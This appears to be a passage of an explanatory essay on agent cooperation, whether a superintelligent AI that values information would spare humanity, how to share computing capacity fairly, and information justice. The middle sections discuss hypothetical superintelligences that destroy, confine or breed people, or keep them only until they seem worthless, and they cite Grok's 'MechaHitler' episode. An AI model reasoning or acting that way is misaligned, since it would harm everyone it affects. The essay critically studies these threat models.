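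Two programs that can read each other's code can still reach an unfair outcome. They could enforce a deal in which one always cooperates and the other defects half the time. The first would earn 1.5 on average and the second 4, but the first would still have no reason to back out, because it would earn only 1 without the deal.

Each player must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run. For present AI systems, reading the code isn't enough, because their behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that nobody can yet fully interpret. A developer that disclosed those numbers to prove its good intentions would also give its rival a working copy of the system.

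### When agents will share

Suppose two laboratories each have half the data on a disease. With half the data, a laboratory has a 20% chance of finding a drug, and with all of it a 50% chance. Their results are independent, and sending a copy of the data costs nothing. The first to find the drug earns 100, and if both find it, each is equally likely to have been first.

| | Expected profit | Chance that somebody finds the drug |
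|---|---|---|
| Neither sends its data | 18 each | 36% |
| Only one sends its data | 15 for the sender, 45 for the other | 60% |
| Both send their data | 37.5 each | 75% |

If the laboratories care only about whether somebody finds the drug, each should send its data whatever the other does. If they care only about profit, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by keeping its own data whether or not it receives the other's. Neither sends anything, and each earns less than half of what it would have earned if both had shared.

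The laboratories could still cooperate in several ways. A contract to split the profit would give each a reason to send its data, though one that knew it was close to success might refuse to sign. They could exchange the data in small batches, so either could stop if the other did. If software agents ran the laboratories and could check each other's code, each could send its data on condition that the other did the same.

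Suppose both laboratories have all the data, but there is only enough processor time for one to analyse it. If they care only about finding the drug, they will agree to give the time to the laboratory with the better method, once they know which one that is. If they care only about profit, each will want the time for itself, and one may have to pay the other to give it up. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A shortage of capacity gives agents more to compete for than a shortage of facts does, but whether they compete also depends on how much their goals conflict and whether they can make agreements they will keep.

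## Whether an AI that values information would preserve humanity

A superintelligent AI that could build fast, cheap processors would have no need to rent time on human brains. It might still want people around as something to observe. In *AI Needs Us?*, Dekan argues that it would:

1. A superintelligent AI wants to learn as much as possible.
2. People are too complex for the AI to compress into a shorter description or simulate perfectly.
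3. Destroying them would therefore destroy knowledge that the AI can't replace.
4. So the AI will keep them.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that this knowledge is worth more to the AI than any other use of the same matter and energy.

### Where the curiosity would come from

Dekan reasons that a superintelligent AI will already have achieved most of its instrumental goals, so learning may be the main thing left for it to do. But an agent that has nearly everything it needs also has less to gain from information, so it would keep learning without limit only if it wanted knowledge for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would. Their *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a superintelligence could test hypotheses without anything like curiosity, just as chess programs win without any feeling of determination.

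Elon Musk hopes to build curiosity into AI. In 2023, soon after he founded the AI company xAI, he said that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023).

A developer who tried this would first have to decide what the AI should be curious about. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on LessWrong, points out that people care far more about what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than about carbon's valence electrons, although the electrons matter more. Human curiosity depends on human values, so giving an AI the same curiosity may be about as hard as giving it the same values.

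Training could also produce the wrong kind of curiosity without anyone noticing. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a developer who rewards an AI whenever it does something that looks curious. The AI might learn to be curious only about things that already exist. During training it would explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune, but later it might forbid people to have children because new children would complicate its picture of the world.

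If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* gives the real example of xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire. xAI clearly didn't get what it asked for, but the episode is only modest evidence for their conclusion, since written instructions are a cruder tool than training.

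### Kolmogorov complexity

Suppose the AI does want to learn as much as possible. Dekan then argues that people are too complex to compress. He supports this with the computer science concept of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of an object.

A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints it has to contain the whole record and is about a million bits long. There are so few short programs that fewer than one such record in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record.

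Dekan suggests that the shortest complete description of a person's life might be as long as the life. Nobody could confirm this, because there is no general method for finding the length of an object's shortest description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The words people say, at least, compress well. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character of English would carry about 4.75 bits. Shannon put the true figure at something like one bit, according to the newsletter article *Everything That Doesn't Compress*. At that rate, everything a person says in 80 years, assuming 16,000 words a day, would fit into about 350 megabytes, the size of roughly ten minutes of high-definition video.

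A description of every atom would be far longer. A person weighing 70 kilograms contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so even 100 bits for each would total 7 × 10²⁹ bits. But most of those bits would record how molecules happened to be moving at one moment. Describing 70 kilograms of air in the same detail would take even more bits, because gas molecules can be arranged in more ways. Alexander warns that an AI whose curiosity followed a formal measure of complexity might therefore want to replace people with random noise.

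A high Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't make something irreplaceable. Anyone with enough storage can copy the results of the coin tosses, even though nobody can compress them. If the AI wanted the position of every atom in a person, keeping the person might well take the fewest resources, but if it only wanted to know what people say and do, it could use a recording.

### Computational irreducibility and chaos

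Dekan's other idea, computational irreducibility, comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it will do is to go through every step. The calendar is reducible. A thousand days from now, the day of the week will be six days on from today's, and we can work that out without counting the days in between.

Wolfram's Rule 30 seems to be irreducible. It starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and adds new rows underneath. A new cell is black if only the left one of the three nearest cells in the row above is black, or if the left one is white and at least one of the other two is black. Nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row without computing the rows before it.

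Rule 30 has low Kolmogorov complexity because its program is very short, but running the program takes a lot of computation. The program for the coin tosses is long, but it only has to print them. Dekan treats program length and the computation needed to run it as much the same kind of complexity, although a person could be complex in one sense and not the other.

If human society is irreducible, the AI can't skip any steps, but it might still take them faster. A simulation that ran a thousand times as fast as the real world would get through a century in about five weeks.

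Dekan's argument from chaos is stronger, because no amount of speed overcomes chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. He cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about colliding billiard balls. We would need to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside the table to predict the ninth collision, and for the gravity of a single electron ten billion light years away to predict the 56th.

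Suppose each collision multiplies the error in a ball's predicted position by ten. If we know the ball's position to within a millionth of a millimetre, our prediction will be out by a millimetre after six collisions and by a metre after nine. Measuring a thousand times as precisely would let us predict only three more collisions. An AI with imperfect measurements of people would likewise lose track of what those particular people were going to do.

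The AI could still learn what people tend to do. A simulated game of billiards soon departs from the real one, but a million simulated games would show how often a ball ends up in a corner pocket. Dekan accepts that rough models work for routine purposes, but replies that a small innovation or a cultural shift could make them inaccurate, and that rare events are often the ones that matter. This makes real people useful as a check on the AI's models, which is a weaker claim than that the AI can't model people.

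An AI that wants to know what people will do next could have a reason to destroy them. Musk has said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the AI could know this most easily if humanity had no future.

Suppose a town could develop in any of 1,024 equally likely ways, so an AI has ten bits of uncertainty about the town's future. Watching the town or destroying it would remove all ten bits. An AI that wanted as little uncertainty as possible might choose whichever was quicker, but one that wanted to find out how towns develop, as the agents that seek information gain would, would have to watch the town.

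### Whether something else would be more interesting

One of Dekan's readers objected that an AI could also keep learning by using human atoms to compute digits of pi. Dekan answers that to become superintelligent, an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things, so it would rather study people than pi.

Pi's digits are indeed simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program generates all of them. But an agent can become very capable by studying complex things without wanting to study them for their own sake, just as a student can learn anatomy only to pass an exam. Dekan has also changed the AI's goal from learning as much as possible to learning about a particular kind of thing, and the argument works only if people are the best available example of it.

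In February 2026, Musk made a similar case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a "minuscule increase" in the number of identical robots, and would "lose the information associated with humanity". He is right that identical robots add little information, since a program that prints a thousand copies of a file is hardly longer than one that prints a single copy.

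But an AI would have other options. Patel suggested that it could make a million varieties of robot, and that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. One of Dekan's readers went further, arguing that the most interesting things are those made to be interesting, whereas humanity, like the rocks, merely happens to exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same objection to almost any goal. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI that loves symmetry. People have two matching sides and make a great many wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by rearranging their atoms or turning their cities into better wheel factories than by protecting them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that valued truth would have equally little use for people. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*,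 also from If Anyone Builds It, adds that an AI that wanted diverse perspectives could design minds that differed more than human minds do and used less energy.

Dekan could answer that, for some purposes, a designed mind is a poor substitute for a human one. An AI that builds a mind chooses many of its features, so studying that mind reveals little about what evolution produces unaided. People provide evidence of this even if they are dull, and a more entertaining replacement can't. This answer works only if the AI cares about what evolution produces, and the AI could also investigate that by studying other species or running experiments.

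### Studying people to prepare for aliens

An AI might want that evidence even if it isn't curious. Suppose its only goal is to make gold atoms. As it spreads through space, it may meet aliens, or AIs that aliens have built, and some could be dangerous. Humanity is the only species it knows of that has built an AI, so human history could help it predict what it will meet. It would then have a reason to preserve its records of that history and run simulations of it.

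This is probably the better argument, because it assumes only that information is useful for pursuing other goals. The stakes could also be very high, since a wrong guess about a hostile neighbour might end the gold-making.

However, humanity is only one example of a species that built an AI. If people turn out to be quarrelsome, the AI won't know how common that is among such species, and it couldn't find out by studying humans in more detail. It would probably learn more from the first alien civilisation it met than from another thousand years of human history. Other AIs might also be better evidence about alien AIs than humans are, and the AI could create new forms of life to test its theories.

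Even if human history is informative enough to be worth studying for billions of years, as a defender can argue, studying it has to compete with other uses of the same resources, and an AI would probably learn less from it over time. One of Dekan's readers expects an AI to need some real people to calibrate its simulations of alien civilisations, but to stop needing them once it has finished.

### Records, samples and small populations

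Storing a record of people would take fewer resources than any other alternative to keeping them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI that valued its history might store our brains in amber or keep a file of how our atoms were arranged.

A record can answer only some questions. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that any set of data supports a limited amount of inference, however long the reasoner has. Nobody could discover gravity from four still images, for instance. If the last villager dies before anyone writes down what the village believed about thunder, an AI may never find out. Living people can also answer questions that the AI hasn't thought of yet.

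But an AI could get that information from far fewer than eight billion people. It would need a random sample of about 9,600 to estimate what share of humanity would do something, usually to within one percentage point. To get within a tenth of a point, it would need about 960,000, or one person in 8,000.

Rare events make a better case for a large population. If some kind of discovery happens once in a million lives, and each life lasts 80 years, a population of 10,000 would produce one about every 8,000 years, while a population of eight billion would produce about 100 a year. Some things also exist only in large populations. Ten thousand people couldn't run a world economy, so an AI that wanted to study one would need far more people or a very good simulation.

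Dekan borrows a moral objection to such simulations from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. A simulated person detailed enough to behave realistically might be conscious, so switching off the simulation could amount to killing everyone in it. This would deter an AI that cared about the people it simulated, but such an AI would probably spare real people even if it had nothing to learn from them.

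### What being kept would be like

Alexander compares a curious AI to a biologist studying fruit flies, and says such research "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". Scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as testing how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

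*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* predicts that an AI that values information would leave poverty and disease alone to see how people cope. The AI might cure ageing for only a few people to study a society with an immortal elite.

People's usefulness would also not ensure that they were treated well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to chickens, which farmers keep in large numbers because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs. Farmers have also bred some chickens with breasts so large that the birds can't walk. An AI that needed human truths, or human symmetry, could likewise confine and breed people.

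A defender could reply that captivity would spoil the experiment, because an AI that wanted to know how free societies develop would have to leave at least one of them free. Provided the AI didn't get more from interfering with that society, this might protect the people in it, but it wouldn't protect anyone else.

Musk pointed out to Patel that people have set aside reserves for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. But people created those reserves mainly because some of them care about chimpanzees, and chimpanzees are still endangered. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humanity could hope for, Musk said that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. That may be so, but those values would then protect people much more than the AI's interest in information would.

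### A reason to wait

Dekan's argument is more convincing as a case for delay. An AI that destroys humanity can't easily undo it, and at first it may not know how useful people will be. Suppose it thinks people have a 10% chance of being worth 500 to it and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. It could destroy them and use their matter and energy for something else, or it could study them until it knows what they are worth, and then choose. The table shows the expected result of each policy, before subtracting what the AI loses by waiting.

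| Value of using humanity's matter and energy | Destroy people now | Keep them for good | Study them, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 50.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, the AI should wait if it would lose less than 40 by waiting. In the bottom row, nothing it could learn would change its decision, so it has no reason to wait. If it could make a record good enough to rebuild people from, it might not need to wait in the middle row either, since it could use the matter at once and still change its mind later.

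Musk's point about robots suggests that the true figure is low. Human bodies make up less than a trillionth of Earth's mass, and Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could use the whole solar system would give up very little by sparing people and the sunlight they depend on.

A superintelligence could use both the Earth and the rest of the solar system, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. The Earth would be a tiny share of its resources, but that share might still be worth more to it than people are. Free people could also build a second superintelligence to compete with the first, so it might lose much more by keeping them than the use of their atoms.

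Even if the AI loses little by waiting, people aren't safe for good. In each of the first two rows, there is a 90% chance that the AI finishes its study, finds that people are worth nothing to it, and destroys them.

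## Dividing computing capacity among people

People already have to divide the world's processors among themselves, whatever a superintelligence might do with them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave an example in *Abundant Intelligence*, a blog post from September 2025. He wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing, maybe AI could figure out how to cure cancer, or it could use the same ten gigawatts to figure out how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. If computing is limited, somebody has to put one ahead of the other. Altman proposed building more computing capacity because "no one wants to make that choice".

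Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts, AI could "maybe" figure out how to cure cancer, and that it could figure out how to provide tutoring. A cure is information, so researchers need to find it only once, and the processors are then free for other work. Providing tutoring is different from figuring out how to provide it, because every lesson needs processor time.

A gigawatt measures the electricity that chips draw, not how much they compute. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed roughly ten gigawatts altogether, according to an estimate in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling its capacity in each of the two previous years. If it kept tripling every year, it would pass ten gigawatts around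 the middle of 2027.

Tutoring might not need that much. Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, ten gigawatts could power about 470 queries a day for each of 1.5 billion students. Fifty queries each would take about one gigawatt, though a tutor that talked, drew diagrams or thought for longer would need more. Both projects might therefore fit into ten gigawatts, with tutoring using the smaller share.

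Altman's answer is to build a factory that produces a gigawatt of new capacity every week, which he expects to take years. At that pace, a second ten gigawatts would arrive ten weeks after the first, but others would want it too. Altman writes in *Sora update #1*, another post on his blog, that people are making far more AI videos than OpenAI expected, many for very small audiences. OpenAI already makes such choices. In 2025, it used about half its capacity for research and training and about half to serve its customers.

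### Three people and twelve hours

Suppose a village has a computer that can provide 12 hours of processing a day. Nadia is losing her sight and wants it to describe what is around her. Tomas is studying to be a nurse, and Victor makes films for his friends. Each can use at most eight hours a day.

| | Well-being now | Gain per hour | Will pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 2 | $1 |
| Tomas | 30 | 3 | $3 |
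| Victor | 60 | 1 | $20 |

The table assumes that we can measure everyone's well-being on one scale, which is a lot to assume. A theory of justice also has to settle what it is dividing in the first place. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) lists resources, welfare and capabilities (what people are able to do or be) as candidates. Here the village is dividing hours, and it could follow any of five rules:

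- Greatest total benefit: each hour goes to whoever gains most from it.
- Priority to the worst off: each hour goes to the worst-off person who can still use it.
- Enough for everyone: the village brings as many people as it can up to some threshold, which we can set at 20.
- Equal shares: everyone gets four hours.
- Sale to the highest bidder: each hour goes to whoever will pay most for it.

| | Nadia's hours | Tomas's hours | Victor's hours | Total gain |
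|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 4 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Priority to the worst off | 8 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| Enough for everyone | 5 | 7 | 0 | 31 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Highest bidder | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

Tomas gets at least four hours under every rule. Victor gets none unless the village divides the hours equally or sells them. Dividing the hours equally gives Nadia no more time than maximizing total benefit does, because Victor's share comes entirely out of Tomas's.

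In a milder version of priority to the worst off, a gain counts for more the worse off the person is, but a large enough gain to someone else can still outweigh it. Nadia would then come before Tomas only if her gains counted more than one and a half times as much as his.

"Enough for everyone" doesn't specify how much is enough or who should get the remaining hours. Nadia reaches 20 after five hours. In the table, the other seven go to Tomas, who gains most. If the village set the threshold at 36 instead, Nadia couldn't reach it even with eight hours, while Tomas could reach it with two. A village that cared only about how many people reached the threshold would then have no reason to help her.

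Institutions also use other rules. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) takes several from the political theorist Jon Elster, including lotteries, greatest need, best outcome and most value added. "Best outcome" and "most value added" can conflict. An hour for Victor brings him to 61, higher than anyone else could get with one hour, but an hour for Tomas adds three times as much. A lottery is most useful when people can't split the good, as when a training run needs a whole cluster of processors at once.

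Altman's proposal to build more computing capacity works in the village if the village builds enough. With 24 hours of computing time a day, everyone could have as much as they can use, and the five rules would no longer conflict. With 16 hours, the village would maximise total benefit by giving Nadia and Tomas eight hours each, as priority to the worst off also requires. But if it sold the 16 hours, Victor and Tomas would buy them all, and Nadia would still get nothing.

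Even 24 hours might not be enough if one person owned the computer. An owner who had to charge everyone the same price would earn $160 a day by charging $20 an hour and serving only Victor. To serve all three, the owner would have to charge $1 an hour and would earn only $24 a day. The owner would therefore leave the computer idle for 16 hours a day, unless a competitor offered to serve the others.

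The rules are harder to apply to the ten gigawatts because nobody knows how likely a cure is. If tutoring is sure to work and the cure has a 10% chance, the cure would have to do more than ten times as much good as the tutoring to have a greater expected benefit. Priority to the worst off doesn't clearly favour either, since a child with leukaemia and a child with no school are both badly off. Under "enough for everyone", basic literacy would probably come before better lessons for students who already have good teachers.

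Equal shares among eight billion people would give each person 1.25 watts, or about 88 queries a day, and cancer researchers would get only what people chose to donate. If the capacity went to the highest bidder, drug companies might buy some for research, but students without money would be bidding against people who want videos. Altman expects companies to sell AI by the meter, like electricity. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*, if computing becomes scarcer, companies will have to charge more or leave some demand unmet.

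### Would money do instead?

The village could give Nadia money and let her decide what to spend it on. She may need medicine more than a computer, and she probably knows what she needs better than the village council does.

Suppose the village gives Nadia $50 a day and sells the 12 hours. Victor will still pay $20 an hour, so he keeps his eight hours. Nadia can now outbid Tomas for the other four, which leaves him with none. She is better off, but the total gain from the computer falls from 20 to 16, and the shortage has moved from her to him. If the village can rent more computers at $2 an hour, though, Nadia and Tomas can each buy eight hours for $16, since Tomas is willing to pay up to $3 an hour. So the case for handing out hours directly is strongest when supply can't grow quickly, as with chips and electricity at present.

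Some people would hand out certain goods directly even if supply could grow, a view the economist James Tobin called specific egalitarianism in 1970. On this view, a society may accept large differences in income and still refuse to let people buy extra votes or wartime rations. An hour of processing for Victor's films doesn't look much like a vote, but giving everyone some processing time would be easier to defend if people came to need AI to get a diagnosis or argue a case in court.

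People given equal hours may not get equal service. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) notes that researchers have treated even a model's accuracy as a resource to distribute fairly. If the model describes Nadia's street badly because it handles her language poorly, she gets less out of each hour than someone it was built for. Giving her more hours or money would be a poor substitute for a model that handles her language better.

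### Primary goods and convergent goals

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society should be concerned with how it distributes primary goods, things a rational person wants whatever else she wants. His list includes rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

This closely resembles the idea of a convergent instrumental goal. Rawls and Bostrom both set aside what people or agents ultimately want and ask what would help them get it. Money is useful on either approach. But Rawls was thinking of people who live together under common institutions, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers any intelligent agent, including one that only calculates pi and has no use for self-respect or freedom of conscience.

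Bostrom uses the idea of generally useful means to predict what agents will pursue, while Rawls uses it to compare how much people have and to settle what they owe one another. A burglar may find a crowbar useful whatever he hopes to steal, but that doesn't entitle him to one. Rawls later tied his list more closely to what citizens need to take part in society as free equals, which moved it further from a claim about what people happen to want. So even if computing capacity is a convergent instrumental goal, we need another argument to show that everyone is entitled to some.

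Anyone making that argument would also have to settle what kind of primary good computing capacity is. Rawls required equal basic liberties, which people couldn't trade away for money. He allowed unequal incomes if the inequality benefited the worst off. Altman writes that access to AI may eventually be "something we consider a fundamental human right", which suggests something like a liberty. If computing capacity is more like income, large differences might be acceptable, and people should probably be free to sell their share.

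### Who has the capacity now

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so the United States had about 20 times as much capacity per person as China and well over 100 times as much as the rest of the world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the major AI data centres that companies have publicly reported in Europe seem to have less computing power combined than a single Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses.

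Private owners held about 85% of AI supercomputing capacity in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of that year, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a single company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

The companies that use this computing capacity don't always own it. Epoch AI measures it by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

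| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million |

These estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Together the five developers were using roughly 40% of the world's 15 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing capacity they use.

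A data centre's location can also be misleading about who uses it and who controls it. OpenAI serves about a billion people around the world, so a student in Nairobi may depend on processors in Texas. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, points out that a country other than the host may be able to claim jurisdiction through the company that operates the site.

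For research, the gap in access is harder to overcome. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to computing a main cause of the divide between countries that do advanced AI research and those that don't. Microsoft has announced a billion-dollar initiative in Kenya that includes a data centre campus, but according to the report, projects like this will probably do little to narrow the divide. The report also found little evidence about what would narrow it.

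### A slice for everyone

In May 2024, Altman proposed a version of equal shares that he called universal basic compute. Under it, "everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute" and can use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. He had earlier supported a basic income trial that, according to TechSpot, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

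In the village, Nadia could sell her four hours to Victor for up to $80 a day, which would leave her much better off than if the village sold all the hours and kept the money. But one person's equal share of all the world's AI computing at the start of 2026 would have been less than three minutes a day on an H100. If an H100 rented for $2 an hour, that share would have been worth about $33 a year.

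Each person's share of computing capacity would grow as companies built more chips, but its price might fall. Altman wrote in 2025 that the cost of using AI of a given quality drops about tenfold every year. If so, a promise of a fixed amount of AI worth $1,000 this year might sell for $100 next year. A promise of a fixed share of total capacity would hold its value better, although nobody can be sure how well.

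The plan is also a poor way to develop a cancer cure, because donors would face a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might be better off if everyone donated, but each person would do better to keep their slice and benefit from a cure developed with other people's slices. Governments usually deal with this problem by taxing people and funding the research themselves.

In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that people who live on credits from a private company depend on it for something they should be able to claim as citizens. She thinks real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes. A supporter could answer that the state could own the capacity, or tax its owners, and hand out the slices itself. Altman has since moved in roughly this direction and now talks of collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else".

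OpenAI has also proposed a "Right to AI", in a 13-page policy paper that Fortune covered in April 2026. In Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, the company argues for a strong baseline of access for everyone and compares AI to electricity. This is closest to "enough for everyone", which the village doesn't have the capacity to provide equally. Nadia needs five hours to reach the threshold, and giving everyone five hours would take 15 hours, more than the village has. The village could give five hours only to people below the threshold, but somebody would have to check who qualified, and some people who need help never apply.

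### Public computers and research grants

A government could also build its own cluster and let people apply to use it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included CalCompute, a public cluster for researchers, startups and community groups. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, which he did. It adds that OpenAI's later "Right to AI" resembles part of the bill, though OpenAI may have objected to other parts. In 2025, California passed a law that set up a consortium to plan CalCompute.

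The main difficulty with a public cluster is that companies spend far more on computing. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion for 2026, and chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones come out. A state that tried to keep up could spend a great deal and still fall behind. However, a public cluster may not have to keep up. A university group can often test a medical model or check a company's safety claims with a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the largest models, and without a public cluster it may not be able to get even that.

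Companies also give some access away. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, to people working on its policy ideas and related ones. More than 400 people and groups had responded by June. Credits like these cost the taxpayer nothing, but the company chooses who gets them, and a researcher who hopes for more may hesitate to criticise it. An independent panel could choose the recipients, though the company could still stop providing the credits.

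### A right to compute

In 2025, Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in the United States. Under Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), the state may restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The law protects people who have computers from government interference, but it doesn't give a computer to anyone who lacks one. Nadia would gain nothing from it, while Victor could run his films with less fear that the state would stop him. A supporter might say that freedom of the press is worth having even though it doesn't give anyone a printing press.

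Other states have considered similar laws. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators to copy, has published a model bill that is essentially identical to Montana's law, according to R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. Arizona passed a narrower law that stops local governments from restricting computing in people's homes. New Hampshire legislators sent their bill for further study in 2026, and it did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*.

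The most serious objection is that such laws could delay a response to a new danger. A government may have to show that a restriction is necessary when the evidence is weakest, before anyone has been hurt. Even ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* acknowledges that some computing resources may pose a high risk to public health and safety. Montana's law requires a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls, but MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed a stronger provision about shutting such systems down.

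NetChoice, a technology trade group, answers in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) that the state could still pass narrow rules, for example to prevent fraud or protect children from deepfakes. But those harms are familiar, and it is harder to write a narrow rule against something nobody has yet seen an AI do.

### Whether spreading capacity spreads danger

Any plan that gives more people computing capacity could give more of it to people who want to do harm. A single slice of universal basic compute would be too small to do much with, but if people can sell their slices, one buyer could collect many. The slices of ten million people would have amounted to nearly 19,000 H100s at the start of 2026. A government could limit how many slices one buyer may hold, though this would also lower the price sellers could get.

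Keeping capacity in a few hands is also dangerous, because whoever controls it could use it against everyone else. In a 2025 post, Altman proposed dealing with the two dangers in order, first making sure that AI systems reliably do what people want, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Someone would have to decide when the first step was complete, and the few companies that held most of the capacity at that point would have a reason to say that it wasn't.

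In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI accepts that some systems may need controls but argues that people can take part in the AI economy without the most powerful models. This is plausible for tutoring, and for Nadia, who needs a program that can recognise a kerb.

How much danger a plan spreads also depends on whether it gives people processors or access to a service that runs on them. If Nadia had her own processor, she could run any program she could find, including one with its safeguards removed. A service could refuse dangerous requests and still describe the street to her, but the company running it would decide what else she could ask.

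## Who should have access to which information

Telling Nadia the bus times takes nothing from Tomas, so his needs can't justify keeping them from her, though they could justify limiting her hours on the village computer. Mistakes in sharing information are also harder to correct than mistakes in sharing processing capacity. If the village gives Victor too many hours this week, it can give him fewer next week, but it can't take back a fact he has learned.

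### Information as a matter of justice

van den Hoven and Rooksby (2008), in *Distributive Justice and the Value of Information*, take a broadly Rawlsian approach to how a society should distribute information, information services and the infrastructure behind them. They describe great enthusiasm for what the World Wide Web offers, and mounting concern that it reaches people unequally, both within countries and between them.

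Access to information is a strong candidate for Rawls's list of primary goods, because people need it whatever they want from life. Nadia can't choose a treatment she has never heard of, or claim a benefit she doesn't know exists. By the test Rawls applied to unequal incomes, someone who withholds a fact from her would have to show that withholding such facts leaves people like her better off.

One objection to the claim that people are owed information is that most facts are useless to most people. Not telling someone how many grains of sand are on Boracay does not wrong them. A defender can limit the claim to information people need to run their lives and take part in politics, such as news, election results, the law and basic medicine.

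Using a fact may take a lot of resources even when copying it takes none. A printed timetable is of little use to Nadia, who is losing her sight. She needs a program to read it aloud, which takes processor time. A right to usable information is therefore partly a claim on computing capacity, which is scarce.

### Privacy

Nadia's clinic has a file on her eyesight. If employers could read it, some might refuse to hire her, and she might stop telling her doctor the truth. Privacy therefore protects both her and the accuracy of medical records.

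However, the clinic's files might together show that a common medicine damages people's eyes. When patients keep their records private, it is less likely that anyone will find out. The clinic could remove the names before sharing the files, but that may not be enough to hide who the patients are. Picking out one person in a town of 20,000 takes about 14.3 bits of information. Date of birth and sex can together supply up to 15.8 bits, because there are about 58,000 combinations over 80 years. If birthdays were spread evenly across those years, about 71% of the townspeople would have a combination that no one else in town had.

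It would be safer for researchers to send the clinic their question and get back only the totals. But even totals can reveal a patient's diagnosis. If the clinic reports 12 cases of eye damage on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, anyone who knows Nadia was the only new patient can work out that she has it. The clinic would have to limit the questions or make the answers slightly less exact. So privacy is a good reason to restrict who reads a particular file, but a much weaker reason to hide what the files show about the medicine.

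### Reward and advantage

The surveyor lost money when her first customer passed her survey to the neighbours, so she can fairly ask people to pay before they read it, even though some may not be able to afford it.

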